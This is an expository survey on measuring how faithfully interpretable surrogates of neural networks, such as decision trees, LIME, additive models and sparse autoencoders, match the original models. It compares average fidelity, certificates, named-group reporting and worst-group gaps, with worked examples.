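# Worst-group metrics and automatic slice discovery for auditing interpretable surrogates of neural networks

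## Surrogates, fidelity and what an average can hide

An interpretable surrogate is a readable model that people use in place of a neural network they cannot read. A cardiologist may want a short decision tree that behaves like a network trained to detect heart disease. A researcher studying a language model may replace one of its layers with a sparser layer whose parts respond to recognizable things, such as Polish surnames. Either surrogate is worth reading only to the extent that it behaves like the original network. Developers usually report this likeness as a single score, called fidelity, averaged over a set of test inputs.

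A surrogate can have high average fidelity yet misrepresent the network on one kind of input, such as older patients or text in a minority language. High average accuracy can likewise hide a classifier's failure on a small share of cases, and machine learning researchers have built tools to detect this. They compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure, or search for subsets where errors cluster. Whether the same tools work on surrogates is less settled.

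### Kinds of surrogate

The decision tree is the easiest surrogate to picture. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, an early algorithm for building one from a network. Trepan runs the network on the training examples and on artificial inputs, then grows a tree using the network's outputs as labels. Because it can always generate more inputs, it doesn't run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, as ordinary tree learners do. On records of 303 heart patients, its trees had about 12 internal nodes, each a test on a few recorded features, and matched the network's diagnosis for 94.1% of test patients.

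An additive model's prediction is a sum of curves, one for each input variable and sometimes one for each pair, so a reader can plot and inspect every curve. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, built such models from a neural network and four other models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant. A nomogram is a chart on which a clinician adds up points. Their method takes the shape of each curve from the network but uses the patients' actual outcomes to choose which curves to keep and how much weight to give them. Pigot and colleagues therefore judged the nomograms by how well they predicted deaths, and they say they did not aim for an exact copy. A nomogram could pass that test and still disagree with its network about many individual patients. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) separates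 the two aims by training one transparent model to imitate a loan risk score and another to predict actual defaults, then comparing the two models.

A single tree or additive model covers all inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which builds a new surrogate for every prediction it explains. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or graying out patches of an image, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few nonzero weights, counting copies close to the original input more heavily. For a flu diagnosis, for example, it lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity elsewhere.

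A language model is too large to replace with a decision tree, so researchers replace parts of it and leave the rest running. One replacement is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations, the numbers the layer passes on, as a few active features and then reconstructs the activations from those features. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure. The model runs up to a chosen layer. The SAE encodes that layer's activations, keeps the k largest features, sets the others to zero and decodes the result. The reconstruction then goes into the remaining layers. If one feature is active on French text, a reader can follow how the later layers use the information that the text is French. Whatever the reconstruction loses may change the model's next-word probabilities.

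A transcoder replaces a computation instead of a set of activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input, with a penalty for using many features at once. An MLP sublayer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. One feature in their transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, responded most to word fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers extended the idea by replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders that span several layers. Such a hybrid is usually called a replacement model.

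The version of the replacement model that Anthropic uses to study a fixed prompt includes error terms that absorb everything the transcoders miss (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). It therefore matches the original model exactly on that prompt by construction, and the match doesn't show how faithful the readable part is. An auditor has to measure fidelity with the error terms left out.

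A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one task. In subject-verb agreement, a simple example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "the keys". To use a circuit as a surrogate, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and check whether the behavior survives. Shi and colleagues describe circuits of roughly 100 SAE features that account for most of the subject-verb agreement behavior in a 70-million-parameter model. The smaller circuits that the original researchers interpreted recovered only about a fifth of it.

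None of these surrogates is guaranteed to match the original everywhere. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that most surrogates need only agree with the original on a finite set of inputs. Exact surrogates exist for some models. For example, an algorithm can compile a random forest, which is a collection of trees, into one tree that gives identical answers on every input. Exact surrogates leave nothing to audit, but for the rest, somebody has to choose a set of inputs and count how often the surrogate and the original agree.

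### Fidelity as an average

The inputs for that count form the audit set, which should contain only examples held out from the fitting of the surrogate. For a classifier, the auditor runs the original network and the surrogate on all N inputs and computes

fidelity = (number of inputs on which the two outputs match) / N.

A disagreement is an input on which the surrogate and the network give different outputs. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) defines surrogate fidelity for classification by how often the two agree, and uses an average relative error when the outputs are numbers. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reports the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms, using the network's labels instead of the true ones.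 Its extracted trees scored 0.956 for a breast cancer network and 0.842 for a prostate cancer network.

The fidelity formula does not include the correct answer, so a surrogate is rewarded for copying a network's mistakes and penalized for correcting them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiment on recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene transcription begins, the surrogate trees matched the truth slightly more often (87.6% of test examples) than they matched the network (85.7%).

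Language models need a finer measure, because their output is a probability for every possible next token. The natural choice is KL divergence. At one position in a text, it is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) is the probability the original network gives v and q(v) is the probability the surrogate gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The average divergence over the audit set measures fidelity, with lower values meaning higher fidelity.

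Many papers report less direct measures based on loss. Dunefsky and colleagues measure how much the model's average next-token loss changes when a transcoder replaces an MLP. "Loss recovered" rescales such a change as the share of the increase in loss from deleting a layer's activations that the reconstruction avoids. Shi and colleagues caution that the scale depends on what "deleting" means, since some researchers set the activations to zero and others to their mean. Any measure based on loss also compares each model with the real text, so a surrogate that predicts some tokens better than the network and others worse can show no change on average while differing from it throughout. KL divergence between the network's predictions and the surrogate's is never negative, so differences on separate tokens cannot cancel in the average.

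### Groups, slices and the arithmetic of averaging

A group is a subset of inputs that the auditor defines before the audit, for example by language, task or sex. The definition can also depend on the network. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists, reports fidelity separately on the test inputs that the network gets wrong, because people often consult an explanation to debug errors. A slice is a subset found by searching the audit results. "Women over 70" can be either, depending on whether someone chose it before seeing the disagreements or because of them, and this affects how far one can trust its score.

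Worst-group fidelity is the lowest fidelity among the groups examined. A fidelity gap is the difference between a group's fidelity and the average, or between the fidelities of two groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found such gaps in real data and summarises them by the largest shortfall of any group from the overall average and by the mean absolute difference over all pairs of groups. Suppose three groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the audit set and have fidelities of 98%, 96% and 90%. Overall fidelity is 97.1%, worst-group fidelity is 90%, the largest shortfall is 7.1 points and the mean pairwise difference is 5.3 points.

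The 5% group in that example barely changes the average, and smaller groups can have much lower agreement without being noticed. In an audit set of 10,000 inputs, 97% overall agreement means 300 disagreements. If the surrogate agrees with the network on only 40% of a slice of 200 inputs (2% of the set), that slice accounts for 120 of the disagreements. The other 180 are spread over 9,800 inputs, where agreement is 98.2%, slightly above the overall figure. If the surrogate's predictions are yes or no, then within the slice the opposite of its prediction would match the network more often than the prediction itself.

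The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. Write D for the overall disagreement rate and s for the share of inputs in the slice. The slice cannot contain more disagreements than there are in total, so its own disagreement rate is at most D/s. Once s is no larger than D, that limit reaches 100% and the surrogate can be wrong about the network on every input in the slice. For an overall fidelity of 97%:

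| Share of inputs in the slice | Lowest fidelity the slice can have |
|---|---|
| 3% or less | 0% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 50% | 94% |

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes a tree with an average fidelity of 89% as "trustworthy as an explanatory tool in most cases". That may well be true of most cases, but the tree could still disagree with the network on every input of a kind that makes up 11% of the data. Average KL divergence gives even less protection, because KL divergence has no upper bound. With an average of 0.05, a slice holding 2% of the inputs can average 2.5, and a slice holding 0.1% can average 50.

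These limits describe what could happen and are not evidence that disagreements cluster. The 300 disagreements in the example trivially form a subset with zero fidelity, whatever the surrogate, so finding that subset is uninformative. A slice is informative only if its members share a property that a person can describe and that would identify new inputs of the same kind.

Still, the way people build surrogates gives some reason to expect clustering. Trepan expands the tree node with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the disagreement rate there. A node that 2% of inputs reach, with 40% fidelity, scores 0.012. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.015 and is expanded first. Since Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, growth may stop before Trepan expands the small, badly represented region. Additive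 models are limited in a different way. The nomograms of Pigot and colleagues represent what the original model does with one or two variables at a time, so one would look for disagreements among patients for whom three or more variables matter jointly.

### Tools built for errors

Worst-group accuracy comes from work on classifiers that relied on spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in most of the training data but do not determine it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for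 hair color in photographs of celebrities, and 82.5% and 65.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. An average can hide such errors because rare groups contribute little to it. A group as rare as those 56 images makes up 1.2% of the data, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

Sagawa and colleagues knew which cue to suspect and could label every image accordingly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that their training method needs group labels for all training and validation examples, and that such labels are often missing in practice. Slice discovery searches for coherent subsets with unusually many errors instead of taking groups as given. It grew out of model debugging, where an engineer has a list of a model's errors and wants to know what they have in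 common.

Worst-group metrics and slice discovery both compare a model's output with the correct answers. In an audit of a surrogate, the original network's output takes the place of those answers. Reference answers are then easy to obtain, because the network will label any input, including artificial ones. But the network may itself be wrong or close to undecided on an input, and it is then unclear how much the surrogate's disagreement with it should count.

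There are four competing answers to how auditors should measure a surrogate's fidelity. The first is to use a single average over a representative audit set, ideally with a statistical guarantee, such as the one *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) derives for a language model's expected loss using its SAE reconstruction. The second is to report fidelity for each of a list of named groups and highlight the worst score. The third is to have an algorithm search for slices where disagreements concentrate, because nobody can list in advance the groups that matter. The fourth is that any audit set drawn from familiar data is too easy, so auditors should test the surrogate on the inputs most likely to make it fail and on data that differ from those used to build it.

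## The case for a single average score

People who read a surrogate in place of a network want to know how often it will mislead them. If the inputs they will meet resemble the audit set, the average disagreement rate estimates the chance that the surrogate will be wrong about the network on the next input. The average also takes less data to estimate than a score for any small part of the inputs, and simple statistical guarantees apply to it.

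### Sample size, stability and ranking

Most of these guarantees rest on Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements all lie in an interval of width W, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than W√(ln(1/δ)/2n). The two-sided version replaces 1/δ with 2/δ. It implies that about 4,600 inputs are enough to estimate a classifier surrogate's fidelity to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the network is.

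Scores for small parts of the data require larger samples. A random sample would need about 460,000 inputs to include 4,600 from a group with a 1% share. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly proves that, in the worst case, estimating the mean over the worst share α of inputs takes about 1/α times as many samples as estimating the overall mean.

Averages also let researchers compare many surrogates on one scale. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on measures that included loss recovered. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how well the benchmark's measures distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and scored ten snapshots of every run. Only seven of 34 measures differed between variants by clearly more than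 chance would produce, and four of those seven were reconstruction averages. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Chanin's test is good evidence that reconstruction averages are stable, though steady progress on reconstruction error is expected because SAEs are trained to minimize it. The test's other measures concern the quality of individual features. None is a worst-group score, so the test doesn't show that averages are more reliable than worst-group scores.

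The average can also settle which of two surrogates does better on its worst slice. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved that when each prediction is either right or wrong, the error rate on the worst share α of the inputs is exactly min(1, average error/α). So if any set of inputs counts as a slice, a tree with lower average disagreement than its rival can never do worse on its worst slice of a given size.

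The argument fails if the inputs in a slice must share a describable property, since one tree may scatter its disagreements while another concentrates them on older women. It also fails for graded measures. Suppose one surrogate differs from the network by 0.1 bits on every input, and another matches the network on 99% of inputs but differs by 5 bits on the remaining 1%. The second has a better average (0.05 bits against 0.1), but its worst 1% slice is 50 times as bad.

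### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) presents the most developed guarantee of this kind for language models. Its certificate is an upper limit on a model's expected loss, calculated using an SAE. If the SAE loses too much of what the model needs for its predictions, the limit becomes too high to be informative.

The SAE proxy is a frozen model with a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) inserted at one layer and only the SAE's 64 largest features kept. The loss on a 32-token sequence is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the actual next token.

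This loss has no upper limit because p can be close to zero, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore use prediction smoothing, a technique from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), which averages each predicted distribution with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens, every loss then lies in an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + V), which is 17.0 bits for Llama-3-8B. Smoothing also raises the loss of a correct prediction made with full confidence from zero to about one bit.

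Three measured quantities enter the certificate:

- The *proxy risk* is the proxy's expected loss.
- The *reconstruction loss gap*, written e here, is the mean over sequences of the absolute difference between the original model's loss and the proxy's. On any sequence, the original model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus this difference. The same therefore holds for the averages.
- The *support mismatch*, η, is the share of inputs that need an SAE feature outside a fixed pool. To build the pool, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran 2.24 million tokens of separate text through the SAE and kept every feature that ranked among the 64 largest at least once. They then restricted the proxy to the pool. Restriction changes nothing on inputs whose features all lie in the pool, and on other inputs it changes the loss by at most Δ. It can therefore change the expected loss by at most Δη.

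Together these give: expected loss of the original model ≤ risk of the restricted proxy + e + Δη.

All three quantities are expectations, and an auditor can only measure them on N held-out sequences. Theorem 1 applies Hoeffding's inequality to each, allowing each a failure probability of δ/3. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ measured proxy risk + measured e + Δ × measured η + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N).

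For Llama-3-8B with the SAE at layer 30, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms, in order, sum to 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.486 + 0.263 = 7.919 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate "non-vacuous" if it is below log₂ V, the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. They also compute a stricter certificate that holds for all possible pools of the same size at once, and they report the first sample size at which it became non-vacuous:

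| Model | Loss of uniform guessing | Model's own loss | Certificate (Theorem 1) | Stricter certificate | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.617 | 7.189 | 9.179 | 13.962 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.966 | 5.938 | 8.340 | 16.906 | 3,008 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.969 | 5.300 | 8.240 | 16.464 | 5,008 |

*All losses are in bits.*

Their earlier bound, in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, needed about 50,000 samples. The three setups differ in their SAEs and layers as well as in model size, so the table does not show that larger models are harder to certify. The ordinary certificate needs far less data than the stricter one. If the measured terms kept their values from 10,000 sequences, Theorem 1 would give a non-vacuous result for all three models with fewer than 100 sequences.

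So small a number also shows how easy the standard is to meet. It comes from a field in which any informative bound was an achievement. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the first non-vacuous bounds for language models held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. In an audit of a surrogate, a non-vacuous certificate can coexist with very poor fidelity, as the results for separate layers of Llama-3-8B make clear:

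| Layer | Loss gap e (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token | Sequences until non-vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.422 | 12.051 | 0.8% | never |
| 8 | 9.856 | 11.142 | 0.0% | never |
| 12 | 6.842 | 7.696 | 14.7% | never |
| 16 | 5.448 | 5.931 | 18.1% | never |
| 20 | 3.450 | 3.868 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.612 | 2.957 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 2.560 | 3.055 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 0.915 | 1.112 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

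*The last column refers to the stricter certificate, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal computed here at intervals of 20,000 sequences.*

At layer 20, even the stricter form of the certificate is non-vacuous, yet the proxy's most likely next token differs from the original model's at almost two thirds of positions. At layer 30, it still differs at one third of positions. The SAE may be at some disadvantage here, because its developers trained it to use 192 features at a time and the test allowed only 64.

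The averages identify the bad layers. For layers 4 to 16, the measured terms alone add up to more than 16.97 bits, so no amount of data would help. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the two models' activations immediately after the replacement and again after further layers. The reconstructions of early layers were worse from the start, and the following layers amplified the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference. The averages also roughly track performance on other tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, replacing layer 4 of Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 36.1 percentage points, and replacing layer 30 lowered it by 5.2.

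An auditor of fidelity can ignore most of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives a tighter bound on that model's loss (5.593 bits for Llama-3-8B at 5,008 sequences). The part that concerns the surrogate is the mean loss gap, e, which one of their lemmas bounds separately. For layer 30 and 10,000 sequences, e is at most 1.15 bits with 95% confidence. This is a usable guarantee of average fidelity on English web text of the kind they sampled.

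### What an average guarantees for a slice

A bound on the average also limits how bad any slice can be. The same bookkeeping as for disagreement rates applies to the loss gap: if its mean is e, a slice with a share p of the inputs can have a mean gap of at most e/p. The smoothed loss adds a cap, because no gap can exceed Δ. The table gives the limits for an average gap of 0.05 bits and for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with Δ = 16.97 bits in both cases:

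| Share of inputs in the slice | Largest mean gap if e = 0.05 | Largest mean gap if e = 0.915 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 17.0 (cap) |
| 1% | 5.0 | 17.0 (cap) |
| 0.1% | 17.0 (cap) | 17.0 (cap) |

A defender of the average can point out that these limits hold for every slice at once, including slices nobody has thought of, and need no correction for the number of slices examined. If e is at most 1.15 bits with 95% confidence, then with the same confidence no slice containing half the text has a mean gap above 2.3 bits. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose the reverse calculation, which fixes the largest acceptable loss and finds the smallest subpopulation size for which the model is sure to meet it. An auditor who tolerates a mean gap of 2 bits could rely on the layer 30 average only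 for slices that make up at least 58% of the text.

The bound e/p is too weak for most purposes. It describes the least favorable case, so the real figure is usually lower, and an auditor can compute it. Li and colleagues use the fact that the worst mean loss over all subpopulations with share at least α equals the mean loss over the worst-off share α of the population, known as conditional value at risk. But this measure is not an average over all inputs, and it requires the larger samples described above.

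The gap varies a great deal between inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal give two short deduction prompts as examples. With the SAE at layer 24, the KL divergence was 0.01 bits on a prompt about a violinist and 1.47 bits on one about an enzyme, where the proxy got the next token wrong. The average for that layer was 2.96 bits. Neither the two prompts nor the average can show whether large gaps cluster on some kind of text.

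### High reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) challenge average scores more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The true features of a language model are unknown, so they built artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained SAEs of four designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. The average score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8).

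When all 3,200 true features were equally common, three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance favors frequent features because it is averaged over all inputs. With 20 features active at a time, a feature active on one input in 10,000 contributes about five millionths of the total variance, so learning it barely raises an SAE's score.

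Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the activations of a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding the feature directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for normally trained SAEs, and did about as well on tests of whether single features are interpretable. When the directions were frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58. Of the measures they compared, explained variance best separated normal SAEs from constrained ones, doing so in all 30 comparisons. A test based on predicting concepts from single features separated them in 21, and a test based on editing the model's factual knowledge did so in 20. However, a high explained variance did not mean that an SAE had found the true features.

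These experiments measure feature recovery, not output agreement. An SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately from the wrong features, and the later layers of the network will then produce nearly the same output. Such an SAE would be a faithful surrogate in the sense used here, but its features would be a misleading list of what the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends treating reconstruction, feature recovery and preservation of behavior as separate outcomes. On that reading, defenders of average fidelity need not claim that a faithful SAE recovers the right features, which is the claim the sanity checks refute.

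The bias towards frequent features is harder to dismiss, because it could affect outputs on rare kinds of input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed about 17,000 features from the Llama-3-8B pool, all those that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. About 89% of the test inputs had used at least one of them, yet the proxy's average loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. Those features may hardly matter to any output, or they may matter a great deal on so few tokens that the average barely moves. The average loss alone is not enough to tell which is true.

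### Reweighting the average

Defenders of the average respond to the problem of rare inputs by giving more weight to any inputs that matter more than their share of the audit set suggests. The standard method multiplies each measurement by the ratio of the input's probability in the population of interest to its probability in the audit set. Developers can also use these weights in training, but here the weights only correct the measurement.

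Suppose an audit set has 9,500 English and 500 Polish documents, and the surrogate's users will read the two languages equally often. Each English document gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 and each Polish one a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. If the mean loss gap is 0.5 bits on English and 4 bits on Polish, the plain average is 0.675 bits and the reweighted average is 2.25 bits. Reweighting assumes that only the mix of inputs changes and that the output for a given input stays the same, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains. That assumption is open to doubt in most applications, but it holds automatically in an audit because the network and the surrogate are both fixed.

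The auditor still has to know the weights. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that most research on reweighting concerns how to estimate them, which requires at least a sample from the population of interest. The audit set must also contain every kind of input that matters, because reweighting cannot correct for inputs that are missing entirely, such as Polish documents.

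Large weights also make the average less stable. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), expresses this loss of stability. In the example it is 1,900, although the auditor measured 10,000 documents. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends checking this figure and limiting extreme weights. Shrinking the weights towards 1 reduces the noise but corrects only part of the mismatch. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on facts the analyst usually does not know, such as how severe the mismatch is.

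Reweighting protects a slice by raising its share p, which lowers the limit e/p on its mean gap. Before reweighting, the average in the example allows a mean gap of up to 0.675/0.05 = 13.5 bits on Polish documents. Afterwards the limit is 2.25/0.5 = 4.5 bits, close to the true value of 4. Slices that nobody thought to weight get no such protection. An auditor who gives Polish documents a weight of 10 has already defined a group, and could report its fidelity separately from the same measurements.

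## The case for reporting named groups and the worst of them

A doctor who consults a surrogate usually knows the patient's age and sex. If fidelity is 97% overall but 80% for women over 70, the doctor needs the lower figure when treating a 75-year-old woman. Supporters of group reporting therefore want developers to publish fidelity for every group that users can recognize and to display the lowest score prominently. Naming the groups in advance also has a statistical advantage, because a bad score then can't result from a long search through the cases where the surrogate's and the network's outputs differ.

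Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe how a gap in explanation quality between groups could do harm. In their example, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. Explanations for male patients reveal the mistake, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgment. Explanations for female patients wrongly list fever and heart rate as the model's reasons, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. The model makes the same mistake for both sexes, so the difference in outcomes comes entirely from the explanations.

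### Fidelity gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in four datasets. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in MIMIC it is to predict deaths in intensive care. The groups in both are men and women. LSAC is used to predict whether law students pass the bar exam, with five racial groups, and the fourth dataset is used to predict reoffending, with two racial groups. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on half of each dataset and kept 10% for the final test. No model received the person's group as an input.

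They then fitted four kinds of surrogate to each original model: LIME, additive models, shallow decision trees and SHAP. SHAP splits a prediction into one contribution per feature, and the contributions add up to the prediction.

Let F be the fidelity over the whole test set, F_j the fidelity in group j, and G the number of groups. The two measures of a gap are

largest gap from average = max over j of (F − F_j)

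mean gap between groups = 2/(G(G − 1)) × sum over all pairs j < k of |F_j − F_k|.

For the neural networks, the results were:

| Dataset | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| LSAC | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| MIMIC | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

*Each cell gives the largest gap from average and then the mean gap between groups, in percentage points of agreement.*

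Gaps were smaller for the logistic regressions, at most 3.7 points from the average. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear models fit a logistic regression better than they fit a neural network.

The distance between the worst group's score and the average can hide a problem that affects a large group, because a large group pulls the average toward its own score. With two groups, this distance equals the gap between them multiplied by the share of the better-served group. On Adult, LIME's distance is 6.9 points, a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes. The worse-served group therefore made up two thirds of the test set, which in these data means men. An auditor who publishes each group's score avoids this problem.

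The result for men also shows that the worst-served group isn't always a minority. For the additive models and trees, Balagopalan and colleagues list the worst group in all 16 combinations of dataset, original model and surrogate. It was the largest group in seven cases, the smallest in six and one of the other racial groups in three. An auditor who checked only minorities would have missed the worst score in almost half the cases.

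SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its contributions add up to the prediction by construction and so always reproduce it. This result is as uninformative to an auditor as the perfect match of a replacement model with error terms. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of features, as people often do to keep an explanation short, gaps appeared. LIME's gaps also grew as they allowed it fewer features.

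The size of the gap between groups also depends on the fidelity measure. The logistic regression for MIMIC predicts death for only about 4% of patients, so a tree can agree with it on almost all patients by predicting survival. The tree's agreement with the regression differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC here is the chance that the tree gives a higher score to a random patient whose death the regression predicts than to a random patient whose survival it predicts.

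### What the significance test can detect

Balagopalan and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the gaps were significantly greater than zero. The test ranks the five values by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and calculates the probability of a sum at least that large if each value were equally likely to be positive or negative. When all five values are positive, this probability is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

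Neither of these gaps can be negative. The gap between groups is an average of absolute values, and the largest gap from average is at least zero because at least one group must score at or below the average. Two groups with identical true fidelity will almost never have exactly equal scores in a finite sample, so five runs without any real gap will normally produce five positive values and a "significant" result. With five runs, the test can reach 0.05 only if all five values are positive, so significance means little more than that no run gave exactly zero.

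The size of the gap is better evidence. The reoffending test set contains about 615 people. If true fidelity were 99% in two groups of equal size, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.6 points, which matches the additive model's gap in the table. The Adult test set has about 4,900 people, and the standard error of the difference between men and women is at most 1.5 points, so LIME's gap of 20.6 points is far too large to be noise.

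The LSAC result is less certain. Its test set has about 2,000 students in five groups, so a group with a 3% share would have about 60. If fidelity in that group were 75%, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and choosing the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gap. A gap of 21.4 points probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is unreliable. For two named groups, Balagopalan and colleagues could have avoided this exaggeration by testing the signed difference, such as fidelity for women minus fidelity for men, which is as likely to be negative as positive if there is no real gap.

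### What readers conclude from a surrogate

People often use a surrogate to check whether the original model treats groups alike. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a bank's model approves 40% of men and 35% of women, the gap is 5 percentage points.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a theorem about how far a surrogate can distort this gap. For each person, take the surrogate's output minus the original model's output. This is the signed residual. Let r₁ and r₀ be its averages in the two groups. Then

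parity gap of the surrogate − parity gap of the original model = r₁ − r₀.

The theorem holds because the surrogate's output equals the original output plus the residual. The surrogate's average in each group therefore equals the original average plus the average residual, and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the result. Balagopalan and colleagues also checked the theorem on trees and found a perfect correlation, which the identity guarantees.

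The theorem concerns signed residuals, and equal fidelity does not make these equal. Suppose a network approves 400 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 400 | 400 |
| Network approves, surrogate rejects | 75 | 30 |
| Network rejects, surrogate approves | 25 | 70 |
| Surrogate approves | 350 | 440 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Mean signed residual | −5 points | +4 points |

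The surrogate disagrees with the network on 100 people in each group, so the fidelity gap is zero. But the surrogate approves 35% of group A and 44% of group B. A reader would conclude that the network favors group B by 9 points, although the network approves both groups at the same rate.

Conversely, a surrogate may match the network on everyone in group A and on only 80% of group B, yet preserve the parity gap exactly if its disagreements in group B cancel. The results for LIME on Adult come close to this. Agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the mean signed residuals differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor should therefore publish each group's mean signed residual alongside its fidelity, as both come from the same measurements.

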